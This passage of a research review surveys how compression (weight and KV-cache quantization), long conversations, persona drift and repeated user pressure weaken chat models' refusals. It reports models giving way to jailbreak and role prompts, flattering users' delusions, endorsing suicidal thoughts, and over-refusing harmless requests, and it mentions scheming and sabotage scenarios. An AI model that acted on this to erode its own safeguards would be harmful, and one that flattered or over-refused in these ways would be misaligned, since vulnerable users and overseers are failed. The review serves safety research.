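| llama.cpp Q2_K, about 2-bit | 6 | 16.4 |
| llama.cpp Q4_K_M, about 4-bit | 6 | 2.7 |

An auditor who tested only Q4_K_M copies would have found almost nothing and missed the serious problem in the AWQ copies. Kadadekar also found nine copies whose refusals fell by at least 10 points while their text quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the original. These included seven of the eleven copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. The most extreme was a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, which would have passed a check of text quality alone because its score rose by 8.5 points, even though it refused 68 points less often on a direct measure of refusal.

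These large losses show degradation, but Kadadekar didn't compare the copies with base models. The study's internal measurements also give no evidence that the copies lost the mechanism for refusing. The refusal direction was almost unchanged in every copy tested, with a similarity to the original of at least 0.97 (1 is identical). The copies that lost the most did begin their refusals differently, with more varied phrases in place of the usual ones.

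Audits also differ in what else they change when they quantize a model. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often harmful requests succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B. For Llama, the success rate rose from 0.3% before quantization to 42.4% after 4-bit AWQ. But the researchers tested the AWQ copy with more random word choice, and the original model complied with 29.8% of requests under that setting. Only about 13 percentage points of the increase can therefore be attributed to quantization.

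The other three methods fine-tune the model as part of the compression. One of them, QLoRA, gave a success rate of 42.3% at 4 bits and 41.7% at 8 bits, even with harmless fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning is the likelier cause of most of the damage, because if rounding were the cause, the much finer rounding at 8 bits should have prevented most of it. With just ten harmful examples, the rate at 4 bits reached 85.3%. These results matter to anyone who uses such methods, but they are weak evidence about the effect of rounding alone.

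### Testing the rounding error itself

In a November 2026 study, Kaya set out to separate the effect of 4-bit rounding from the effect of disturbing the weights in general. If every other change of the same size also made a model refuse less, the model would be fragile, and quantization would be one of many ways to reveal it. If only the actual rounding error did this, the drop in refusals would depend on that error's particular pattern. Kaya registered the main tests in advance and ran them on the chat models Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

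The first step was to measure how much the results vary when nothing important has changed. When the models always chose the most probable token, repeating a run with the same weights produced identical text. Copies rounded to 8 bits predicted text almost as well as the originals, but only 7% to 35% of their replies, depending on the model, matched the originals' word for word. The judge's label changed for 9.6% of prompts in Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% in Llama and 3.0% in Qwen3-4B. These changes went in both directions, leaving net shifts of +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero.

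This 8-bit null, as Kaya calls it, is a useful standard for the whole literature. A study that counts only the prompts a compressed model stopped refusing will find some even when the overall refusal rate hasn't changed. Kaya therefore gave the same prompts to each compressed copy and its original and compared their overall refusal rates.

In the main test, Kaya gave each model 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, to measure how readily each copy would continue it. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. The other two models showed no significant change.

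Kaya also labeled 400 pairs of replies without knowing which copy had written which. The rise for Qwen2.5-3B was 19.4 points by these labels, with a wide 95% interval of 6.0 to 33.4. The judge's estimate also showed a rise but differed in size, probably because of replies that hit the 128-token limit. The judge tended to look for harmful content already in the reply, whereas Kaya counted a reply that had clearly begun to deliver it.

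In a second test, the models wrote the whole reply themselves to each of 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's refusals). Qwen2.5-3B didn't change significantly, but Llama-3.2-3B did, and in the opposite direction. The original complied with 45.0% of the prompts and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%, a fall of 10.3 points before rounding. The copy also refused more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5%, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Its refusals of ordinary safe requests stayed about the same.

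Kaya then built models with altered versions of the rounding error, which is each rounded weight minus the original weight. Adding the unaltered error to the original model at full precision reproduced the 4-bit copy's behavior, as expected. For each altered version, Kaya either reversed the error's sign (mirrored), halved it, doubled it, shuffled it among neighboring weights, or replaced it with random Gaussian noise. The mirrored, shuffled and Gaussian versions changed the weights by as much as the real rounding had. The table gives the change from the original model in points, and positive numbers mean more compliance.

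| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply started for it | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real 4-bit error, added at full precision | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
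| Gaussian noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The random versions average close to zero in both models, at +0.4 and −1.1 points. The real error has a consistent effect that grows with its size, and its mirror image produces an estimated shift in the opposite direction in both models, although neither reversal is statistically significant on its own. The pattern is less clear in Llama, where the shuffled errors alone produced about half of the real shift. With only six random versions per model, the experiment gives a rough estimate of the effect of an arbitrary disturbance. But it is good evidence that the particular rounding error, and not just its size, determined which way each model moved.

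Other quantization methods support this conclusion. AWQ raised Qwen2.5-3B's harmful continuations by 4.8 points, much as simple rounding had, but left Llama's response to jailbreaks roughly unchanged. Q4_K_M had no significant effect on either model, which fits Kadadekar's results for that format. The shifts also didn't follow the loss of general ability, which Kaya measured by how well each copy predicted the original model's harmless replies. The format that most damaged Qwen2.5-3B's predictions didn't make it more compliant. With half the real quantization error, Llama predicted these replies almost as well as the original, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points.

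If 4-bit rounding mostly undid alignment training, it should push models toward their base versions regardless of the rounding method. Llama instead refused more requests, including harmless ones, which looks more like exaggerated caution than lost training. Qwen2.5-3B could still have reverted. If its rounding error happened to point toward the base model, that error would increase compliance, the opposite error would reduce it, and shuffled versions would do neither. Testing this would require giving the same prompts to the base model, which Kaya did not do.

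The study covers three small models, and one person supplied all the human labels. It can't rule out a more uniform effect in larger models or at lower precision. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and testing every 4-bit copy against its original, because none of the study's measurements could predict which copies would change.

### Bias and the willingness to answer "unknown"

Besides refusal, alignment training teaches models to avoid social stereotypes. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested whether compressed models fall back on them. They used 12,148 questions whose context doesn't contain the answer, such as which of two people from different groups did something wrong. The right response is always "unknown". Three models with 4 to 7 billion weights answered each question five times at each of five levels of precision.

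Rath and Maliakkal examined questions to which a model had never given the stereotyped answer at full precision. At 8 bits, the model gave that answer at least once to fewer than 1% of these questions. The share was 2.2% to 5.6% at 4 bits and 6.0% to 21.1% at 3 bits, depending on the model. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), was a poor warning of this change. At 3 bits, Mistral 7B's perplexity rose by 10.2%, while the model gave a stereotyped answer to 17.7% of these questions. In the paper's abstract, the rise in perplexity at 4 bits is below 3% for all three models, but in the detailed results it is 2.8% to 10.5%.

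They interpret these results as a return to the statistical associations of the raw training text, but their figures suggest that guessing is a simpler explanation for much of the change. Between full precision and 3 bits, the average share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, and the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. Since each question has three possible answers, the share naming the other person must have risen from about 6% to about 13%. The models therefore shifted their answers from "unknown" to the two people almost equally, as they would if they were guessing.

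Compression also reduced the rate of stereotyped answers from 95.8% to 70.6% on questions where the models had always given them. If compression were restoring the base model's stereotypes, it wouldn't obviously weaken existing ones. Guessing can't explain everything, since Mistral at 3 bits chose the stereotyped answer slightly more than a third of the time. But without results from the base models, the study is better evidence that compression makes models less willing to admit uncertainty than that it restores an earlier bias.

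In Al Hakim and colleagues' results, the direction of the change also varies with the test. Many of the results are improvements, although they conclude that quantization consistently makes fairness worse. Qwen 2.5 7B improved slightly under all five methods they tried on a measure that combines language ability with freedom from stereotypes. With one method, Gemma 7B moved closer to neutral on English sentence pairs but further from it on French ones. They also found that safety declined more in Korean and Arabic than in English, so an English-only test may miss some of the harm.

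### Compressing a model's working memory

Engineers often save memory in another way, by storing the model's key-value cache, or KV cache, at lower precision, which leaves the weights unchanged. For every token, each layer computes two lists of numbers: a key, which affects how much later tokens attend to that token, and a value, which carries the information they receive. The cache stores these lists so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. It grows with the conversation and can eventually take up more memory than anything else.

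This kind of compression makes the model's record of the current conversation less exact but leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't undo any training. If refusals still disappear, then losing refusals at low precision doesn't by itself indicate a return to an earlier checkpoint.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. They measured the share of a model's original refusals that turned into compliance when they compressed the cache. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits, although its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original. The 15.2% leaves out any refusals gained, so it may overstate the net change.

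No level of compression was safe for every model. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.8% of its refusals at 4 bits, but 58.1% at 2 bits. Gemma 2 9B largely kept its refusals at 3 bits, but lost 91.8% at 2 bits. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 90.3% at 4 bits, but it had already broken down in other ways at 6 bits, where its perplexity was 1,803 times the original and its score on an instruction-following test had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. Some of its apparent compliance may have been garbled text that didn't look like a refusal.

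At 2 bits, some models refused more safe prompts and also complied with more unsafe ones. Yi 1.5 9B's refusal rate on safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, and it complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. It had largely lost the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, which is different from returning to a more permissive state.

Cache formats with the same number of bits can also differ in how much they weaken refusals. With the simplest 8-bit cache compression, Qwen 2.5 7B lost only 0.2% of its refusals. But vLLM, a popular program for serving models, offers 8-bit formats that use some of their bits to cover a wider range of numbers, leaving fewer for precision. The same model lost 7.1% of its refusals with one of these formats and 30.3% with another. Kaya's advice to prefer 8 bits for weights therefore doesn't apply to every 8-bit cache.

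Xu and colleagues trace many of the failures to the step size. In the simplest scheme, all the positions in a layer's lists, called channels, share one step, and the channel with the widest range determines it. If one channel runs from −8 to 8, four bits give a step of about 1, and every value in a channel that stays between −0.4 and 0.4 rounds to zero. A model whose refusals depend on such narrow channels can stop refusing even though most of its activity is preserved. Perplexity reflects all of that activity, so it may hardly change.

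This explanation leads to different repairs for different models. Giving each group of 64 channels its own step cut losses from about 92% to 2.7% for Gemma at 2 bits, but only from 90.3% to 88.2% for Qwen at 4 bits. Keeping the cache for Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits reduced its losses to 1.9% and used 7% more memory. A diagnostic test that takes about 35 minutes on one graphics processor identified a helpful repair for all nine main models, though Mistral still lost 7.3% of its refusals after the repair.

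Compression saves the most memory in long conversations, and it may also do the most harm there. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five models with compressed weights on inputs of at least 64,000 tokens and on tasks that require long answers. Accuracy fell by about 0.8% on average at 8 bits, but by as much as 59% with 4-bit methods on some long inputs. The effect again depended on the model. One 4-bit method lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 32% on a task where it barely affected Qwen 2.5 72B.

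These tests measured ability, not safety. Xu and colleagues added up to 8,192 tokens of filler before harmful requests and found that it didn't systematically worsen the loss of refusals. Those inputs were still far shorter than the ones on which Mekala and colleagues found problems, so it's unclear whether compression and very long inputs together weaken refusals more than either does alone.

### Repairs

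One way to protect alignment is to make it part of the compression goal. Most advanced methods adjust a model before rounding to keep its output as close as possible to the original. Wee and colleagues added a contrastive loss, which rewards the compressed model for staying close to the chat model's most probable tokens and penalizes it for resembling the base model where the chat and base models differ most. They rounded both the weights and the model's internal activity to 4 bits and measured safety with multiple-choice questions.

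| Model | Base, full precision | Chat, full precision | Best other 4-bit method | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3 | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.7 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 61.9 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The new method scored highest in all three cases, but the gain was clear only for Llama 3.1. Pushing that model away from its base version helped, so it may have lost some of its safety by moving back toward the base. But the evidence is weak, because the benefit didn't grow steadily with the strength of the push. A moderate setting scored 58.1, a stronger one 60.1 and the strongest 59.0. As with Llama 3.1, simple rounding broke the other two models, leaving their scores well below those of their base versions.

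Chen and colleagues instead repair the model after compression. Their method, Q-resafe, uses the original model to create examples of safe replies, then trains the compressed model to prefer them, changing only the weights that matter most for safety. They report that it restored safety to about the original models' level with little loss of usefulness. Wee and colleagues object that this requires extra data and works only when some weights stay at higher precision.

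Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization to restore refusals weakened by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ordinary instructions mixed with harmful examples, in proportions from 0 to 20%, which made it refuse less. They had also trained a probe on each layer of the original chat model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. When they quantized the fine-tuned model to 8 bits, they chose the scaling so that the probes would again classify activity from harmful requests as harmful, while activity from harmless requests stayed about the same.

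Averaged over the five mixtures, the share of harmful replies fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, compared with 12.7% for the best rival method. Accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.2%. The process took less than 40 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The method was designed to use quantization to move a model back toward its earlier, safer behavior.

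## Does a model's character change over a long conversation?

Developers have reported that safe behavior can weaken over a long conversation. The best-known example is OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after reports of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. OpenAI said that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that, in long ones, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages it gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

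The statement included no failure rates. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. The safety of a newer version of GPT-5 also held up better as conversations about self-harm grew longer.

In a further update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT to use earlier signs of distress or harmful intent when interpreting later requests. It had also added safety summaries, short notes that carry such signs from one conversation to another for a limited time. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's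 default model, were 39% and 52% respectively.

These percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The tests also measure something slightly different from the problem OpenAI first described. A model could miss a pattern of risk spread over many messages even if it answered each message as it would have at the start. Measuring drift, the gradual change of behavior within one conversation, requires giving a model the same request early and late in the conversation.

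### Finding the assistant inside a model

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift in three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that shows how close it is to the default assistant.

The researchers wrote instructions for 275 characters, such as a gamer, an oracle and a consultant. Each model answered 240 questions as each character, under five versions of the instructions, which gave 1,200 answers per character. A judge model discarded the answers in which the model hadn't really taken on the role. The researchers then averaged the model's activity over each character's remaining answers, which gave one list of numbers per character, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default assistant minus the average for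 all the fully played characters.

A separate analysis supports this choice of direction. Lu and colleagues looked for the single direction that best accounted for the differences among the characters, and in all three models it closely resembled the axis. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and ghosts, bards and tricksters at the other. The default assistant was next to the evaluators, almost at the edge of the range.

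Pushing a model's activity along the axis also changed its behavior. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed it away from the assistant end of the axis, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

The axis is only one way to summarize a complicated character. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line probably can't capture everything about the assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis and uses it as a measuring scale rather than as the single true direction of the assistant.

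### Subjects that move a model away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues studied how models move along the axis in conversation by having another model play the user. They used three models for this role (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) so that the results wouldn't depend on one model's behavior. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. The model under test received no system prompt, the instructions that normally come before a conversation.

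In conversations about coding and writing, the models moved slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they drifted far toward the other end. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user.

The model moved furthest from the assistant end of the axis after users pressed it to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience felt like, disclosed emotional distress, or asked it to write in a particular voice. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept it near the assistant end. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore depended more on the user's latest message than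 on its own previous position, although what a user says also depends on the conversation so far.

The further a model's reply was from the assistant end, the more likely its next reply was to be harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The researchers tested this in a separate experiment by giving a model one of 275 roles, asking it an unrelated question, and then asking it a harmful one. They combined 2,750 openings with 440 harmful questions. First replies near the assistant end were almost never followed by harmful ones. The role also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

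That experiment assigned the roles deliberately, while the evidence that spontaneous drift leads to harm comes from a few case studies. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen hedged at first but ended up telling the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama was cautious at first with an increasingly isolated user, later claimed a special relationship with them, and finally endorsed what it should have recognized as suicidal thoughts.

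Conversations with real users have produced similar failures. *DelusionEval* (2026) built 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals while using chatbots, then had other models continue each one. Newer models, larger models and models that reason before answering were not consistently better at avoiding behavior linked to delusions. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language grew over repeated exchanges, though interventions during the conversation could reduce it.

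Neither result shows that the chatbots had stopped acting as the default assistant, because that assistant can also reinforce a delusion by being too agreeable. Lu and colleagues attribute Qwen's replies partly to flattery of the user's beliefs. Movement along the axis and excessive agreement may occur together without one causing the other.

### Keeping activity near the assistant

If movement along the axis contributes to harm, then preventing the movement should reduce it. Lu and colleagues tested this with a method called activation capping. At selected layers, a program measures how far the model's activity lies along the axis and raises any value that falls below a set minimum:

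h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis, and τ is the minimum position. Suppose v has length one and τ is 5. If the position is 7, then 7 − 5 = 2, and the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 2, then 2 − 5 = −3, and the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the program adds three units of v, which raises the position to 5. Activity in other directions stays the same.

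The researchers set the minimum near the assistant's average position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on prompts that tell a model to adopt a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts had succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a character prompt. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Even at the lowest starting rate, that cut would leave about a quarter of all replies harmful.

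The researchers also replayed the case studies with the same user messages. With capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion, and Llama recognized the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. These replays suggest a model's position on the axis helps cause the behavior, but there were only a few, and a real user would have responded differently to the safer replies. The study also included no reasoning models or leading commercial models.

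### Coding doesn't always preserve the usual manner

Coding kept models near the assistant end in conversations of 15 turns, but real coding sessions can last for hundreds. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 long sessions from people working with coding agents. They paused copies of a session at different points and asked the model in each copy unrelated questions about itself, such as its favorite programming language. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but name Python and explain why after hours of debugging.

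The models answered the same questions after a real coding session and after meaningless filler text of equal length and similar structure, to separate the effect of the session from that of length alone. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how closely an answer matches the usual assistant, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the session than after the filler. The gap was often present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily. Coding agents automatically summarize older text to save space, but this didn't reliably remove the gap.

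This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding about coding. They measured models answering coding requests, whereas Ding and colleagues changed the subject to the model itself, and questions of that kind move models away from the assistant persona. The filler comparison shows that the earlier text also affects the answer. But stating a favorite language is a change of manner, not a safety failure. Whether models break rules during hours of autonomous work is a separate question.

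### Sliding back to the assistant

In these experiments the models started as the default assistant, so any large shift had to be away from it. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) instead told seven models to play one of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the spaceship computer HAL 9000, and continued the dialogues for over 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews about the character's life. Others used ordinary requests from real chatbot users, such as asking for recipes or travel plans.

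The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from no history to the full length, and added the same test questions after each cut. They repeated this with each model without a role, to compare the results directly with the default assistant. Even the longest dialogues fit within the models' context limits, so no instructions were cut off.

The models played their characters less faithfully as the conversations went on. In the dialogues made of ordinary requests, the decline was significant by round 7 and never reversed. In the interviews, it became significant only in the final rounds. The models' measured personality traits became less like the characters' and more like those of the same models without a role. Phrases typical of the characters became rarer, and phrases typical of the default assistant became more common. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the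 characters from the default assistant had fallen by 41%.

Safety improved as a result. The models in character at first complied with more harmful requests than the default assistant did, but their refusal rate rose toward the default assistant's as the dialogue went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, initially gave a suggestive answer to a question about killing someone painfully, but refused outright after 102 rounds. In the interviews, though, models also refused harmless requests more often, including one about staging a massacre for a television show.

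Luz de Araujo and colleagues write that "models regress toward their baseline behavior", meaning the behavior of the default assistant, not the base model. Their evidence for this is unusually good because they compared each model with and without a role on the same questions, after dialogues of the same kind and length. Larger models held their roles better, but even the largest returned toward the baseline.

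A model's return to its default character is an improvement only if the role was less safe than the default. A tutor instructed to guide students with questions would fail at its job if it started giving them the answers, even though nothing it said was harmful. An operator's safety rules might fade over a conversation in the same way a character does.

### Do early instructions lose their weight?

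The usual explanation for this slide is that instructions at the start of a conversation lose influence as more text follows them. Li, Liu and colleagues proposed it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), after having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different instructions. One copy might be told to answer in French, for example, and the other to sound joyful. Over eight rounds, Llama 2 70B followed its own instruction less and less and began to adopt its partner's.

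The explanation depends on attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from earlier tokens. For each new token, a model distributes a fixed total of attention over all the tokens before it. If it spread attention evenly, instructions of P tokens would receive a share of P/(P + t) after t tokens of conversation. Instructions of 500 tokens would get half the attention after 500 tokens of conversation and 1% after 49,500.

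Li and colleagues found that a smaller Llama 2 model's attention to its instructions stayed roughly constant within each reply but dropped sharply between turns. They showed that this loss of attention and the model's drift from its instructions occurred together, and hypothesized that the first caused the second.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the lost influence more directly. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and compared the model's internal activity at each point. Because the later text was identical, any difference had to come from the prompts. After t tokens, the difference shrank approximately as

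difference ∝ t^(−α),

with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in the later layers of trained models. Text ten times as long therefore left only 20% to 28% of the difference. Untrained models of the same design lost it more slowly, so training had made the models forget their prompts faster. These measurements covered about 2,000 tokens at most, far less than a long chat. The accompanying theorem, which says that the influence eventually vanishes if the later text is held fixed, gives no useful estimate at such lengths.

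Xiang also found that artificially increasing attention to an instruction made models follow it better, which is evidence that lost attention contributes to the problem. But the models also began to echo the instruction in their replies.

This mechanism fits the models that stopped playing their roles. The role was a short description at the start, and as its influence faded, the models returned to the default assistant that alignment training had built into their weights. The mechanism may also explain why the interviews preserved characters for longer. If most of a prompt's lasting influence comes through the text the model writes in response to it, then a hundred answers in Lestat's voice would keep prompting the model to answer as Lestat, whereas a hundred recipes would not. Luz de Araujo and colleagues still found a difference between the two kinds of dialogue when they compared dialogues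 with the same number of tokens, so length can't be the whole cause.

The mechanism doesn't explain drift away from the assistant. The models that drifted during conversations about therapy and philosophy had no system prompt whose influence could fade, and alignment training has no position in the text, so it can't fade in the same way. The content of the text also mattered more than its length. Coding conversations with the same number of turns kept the models in their usual range, and in *ContextEcho*, filler text had much less effect than a real session of the same length.

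### What reminders can restore

If fading instructions cause drift, repeating them should reduce it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Four judge models rated how strongly the student showed symptoms, from 0 to 54, at seven points over 28 turns.

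Each reminder was a short note to remember the role, the full description of the role, or a new instruction to correct symptoms that had become too weak or too strong. The researchers gave the first two kinds either on a fixed schedule or only when the ratings had moved by more than a set amount. They removed each reminder from the text after one reply. The last column in the table shows how much each reminder slowed the decline after the second rating.

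| Reminder | Average score at start | Average score at end | Slowing of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | n/a |
| Short note, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short note, when ratings moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, when ratings moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction, when ratings moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

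Every reminder helped, but none stopped the drift. When the full description was repeated on a fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points between ratings if there was a reminder in that interval and fell by 5.2 points if there wasn't. The 5.2-point drop includes an early decline before the first reminder, so it exaggerates the contrast. Even so, one would expect this pattern if instructions work best when they are recent.

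The tailored instruction did much better than repeating the original description, which suggests that the description's fading influence is only part of the problem. A model may also need help applying a general description to the current topic. But the tailored version differed from the others in several ways, including by telling the model exactly which of the rated symptoms to adjust, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

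In the coding sessions, one short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and demonstrated the expected style returned nearly all the models tested to their usual manner. Ding and colleagues also inserted placebo exchanges, and the results suggest that the benefit may come from a general reset of style rather than from the reminder itself.

### Where a conversation settles

*Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models diverged from a reference over many turns, and found that the divergence fluctuated around a limited level instead of growing steadily. This plateau could occur simply because the model's assigned role loses influence over the conversation, since the model can't drift any further from the role once that influence is gone. But it could also mean that something draws the model toward a particular way of behaving.

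In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for such pulls. An attractor is a state that a system tends to approach from many different starting points. Ko and Geiping had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or another model, and converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style.

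When models debated copies of themselves, the debates started out similar but ended in a way specific to each model, whatever the topic. The same happened when both copies had a neutral role instead of opposing sides. Claude Haiku, for instance, tended to comment on the conversation itself, while Grok remained argumentative. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated its own copy. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way toward its partners' usual endpoints, and Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way.

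Attractors can be undesirable. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's report that copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, repeatedly ended in what the company called "spiritual bliss", with philosophical reflection giving way to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. This happened without a hostile user or harmful request. A model's conversation partner can thus draw it away from both its assigned role and its ordinary assistant behavior, as when Llama 2 began to follow its partner's instruction.

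### Which way a model drifts

A model can move away from its assistant character and back again within a single conversation. In a case study by Lu and colleagues, the first message told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen moved far from the assistant end and answered unethical requests. It stayed there while the user asked about the broker's background, but moved back when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Once back in the assistant's usual range, it refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests.

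The direction of drift therefore depends on where a model starts and what the conversation is about. A model that starts as the default assistant can drift away from that character when the user wants intimacy or asks about the model's inner life. A model that starts in another role tends to return to the default, especially if the user asks for practical help. This return makes the model safer if the role was less cautious than the default.

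Neither direction has been shown to lead back to the base model. Lu and colleagues found that Gemma's base version already distinguished characters in nearly the same way as its chat version, and that pushing base models toward the assistant end made them describe themselves more like helpful human professionals. The characters that a drifting model takes on may therefore draw on patterns that predate alignment training. But the researchers didn't give the base models the conversations in which the chat models drifted, so they didn't test for reversion.

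## Does a model give way when a user keeps pressing?

Models can drift in long conversations even when the user is friendly. Some users also press the model by repeating a harmful request, claiming expertise, or insisting that a correct answer is wrong. A model that gives way may be losing the effects of its alignment training, or it may be putting helpfulness ahead of honesty and safety.

### Repeated harmful requests

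In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 26B. They used two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, so both sides were equally capable. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

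In the short conversations, the assistant wrote two alternative replies at each step, and the simulated user wrote two alternative responses to each of those. This produced a tree of 2,048 conversations, each with six assistant replies. The researchers built ten trees for each model and request. A full tree of long conversations would be too large, so they instead sampled 2,500 individual conversations for each model and request, each with 51 assistant replies. The table gives the share of replies labeled safe.

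| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Safety began to fall around the second reply, then declined more slowly. The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so the later figures combine models that had just given way with models that had given way much earlier.

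The simulated user's messages generally became safer as the assistant's replies became less safe. More openly harmful messages alone therefore can't explain the decline, although a user may still pursue a harmful goal indirectly through messages that look harmless. Salmani and Lewis warn that the conversation's length, the user's accumulated messages and the model's own earlier replies all change together. Their experiment can't show which of these matters. Researchers could test this by making the same request after an equally long harmless conversation, or by replacing the model's earlier concessions with refusals.

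The study also covers only two requests and relies on one automatic judge, whose labels the researchers did not check against human labels. It is good evidence that a safe first reply doesn't guarantee safe later ones, but it doesn't show how often models give way in general.

### What a common factor can show

Petrova and Burden tested a wider range of pressures on 24 models. Their 904 scenarios fall into six categories: honesty, safety, avoiding manipulation, robustness to adversarial users, corrigibility (accepting human correction) and scheming, which includes sabotage and power-seeking. In many scenarios, the user presses further only if the model first shows some weakness.

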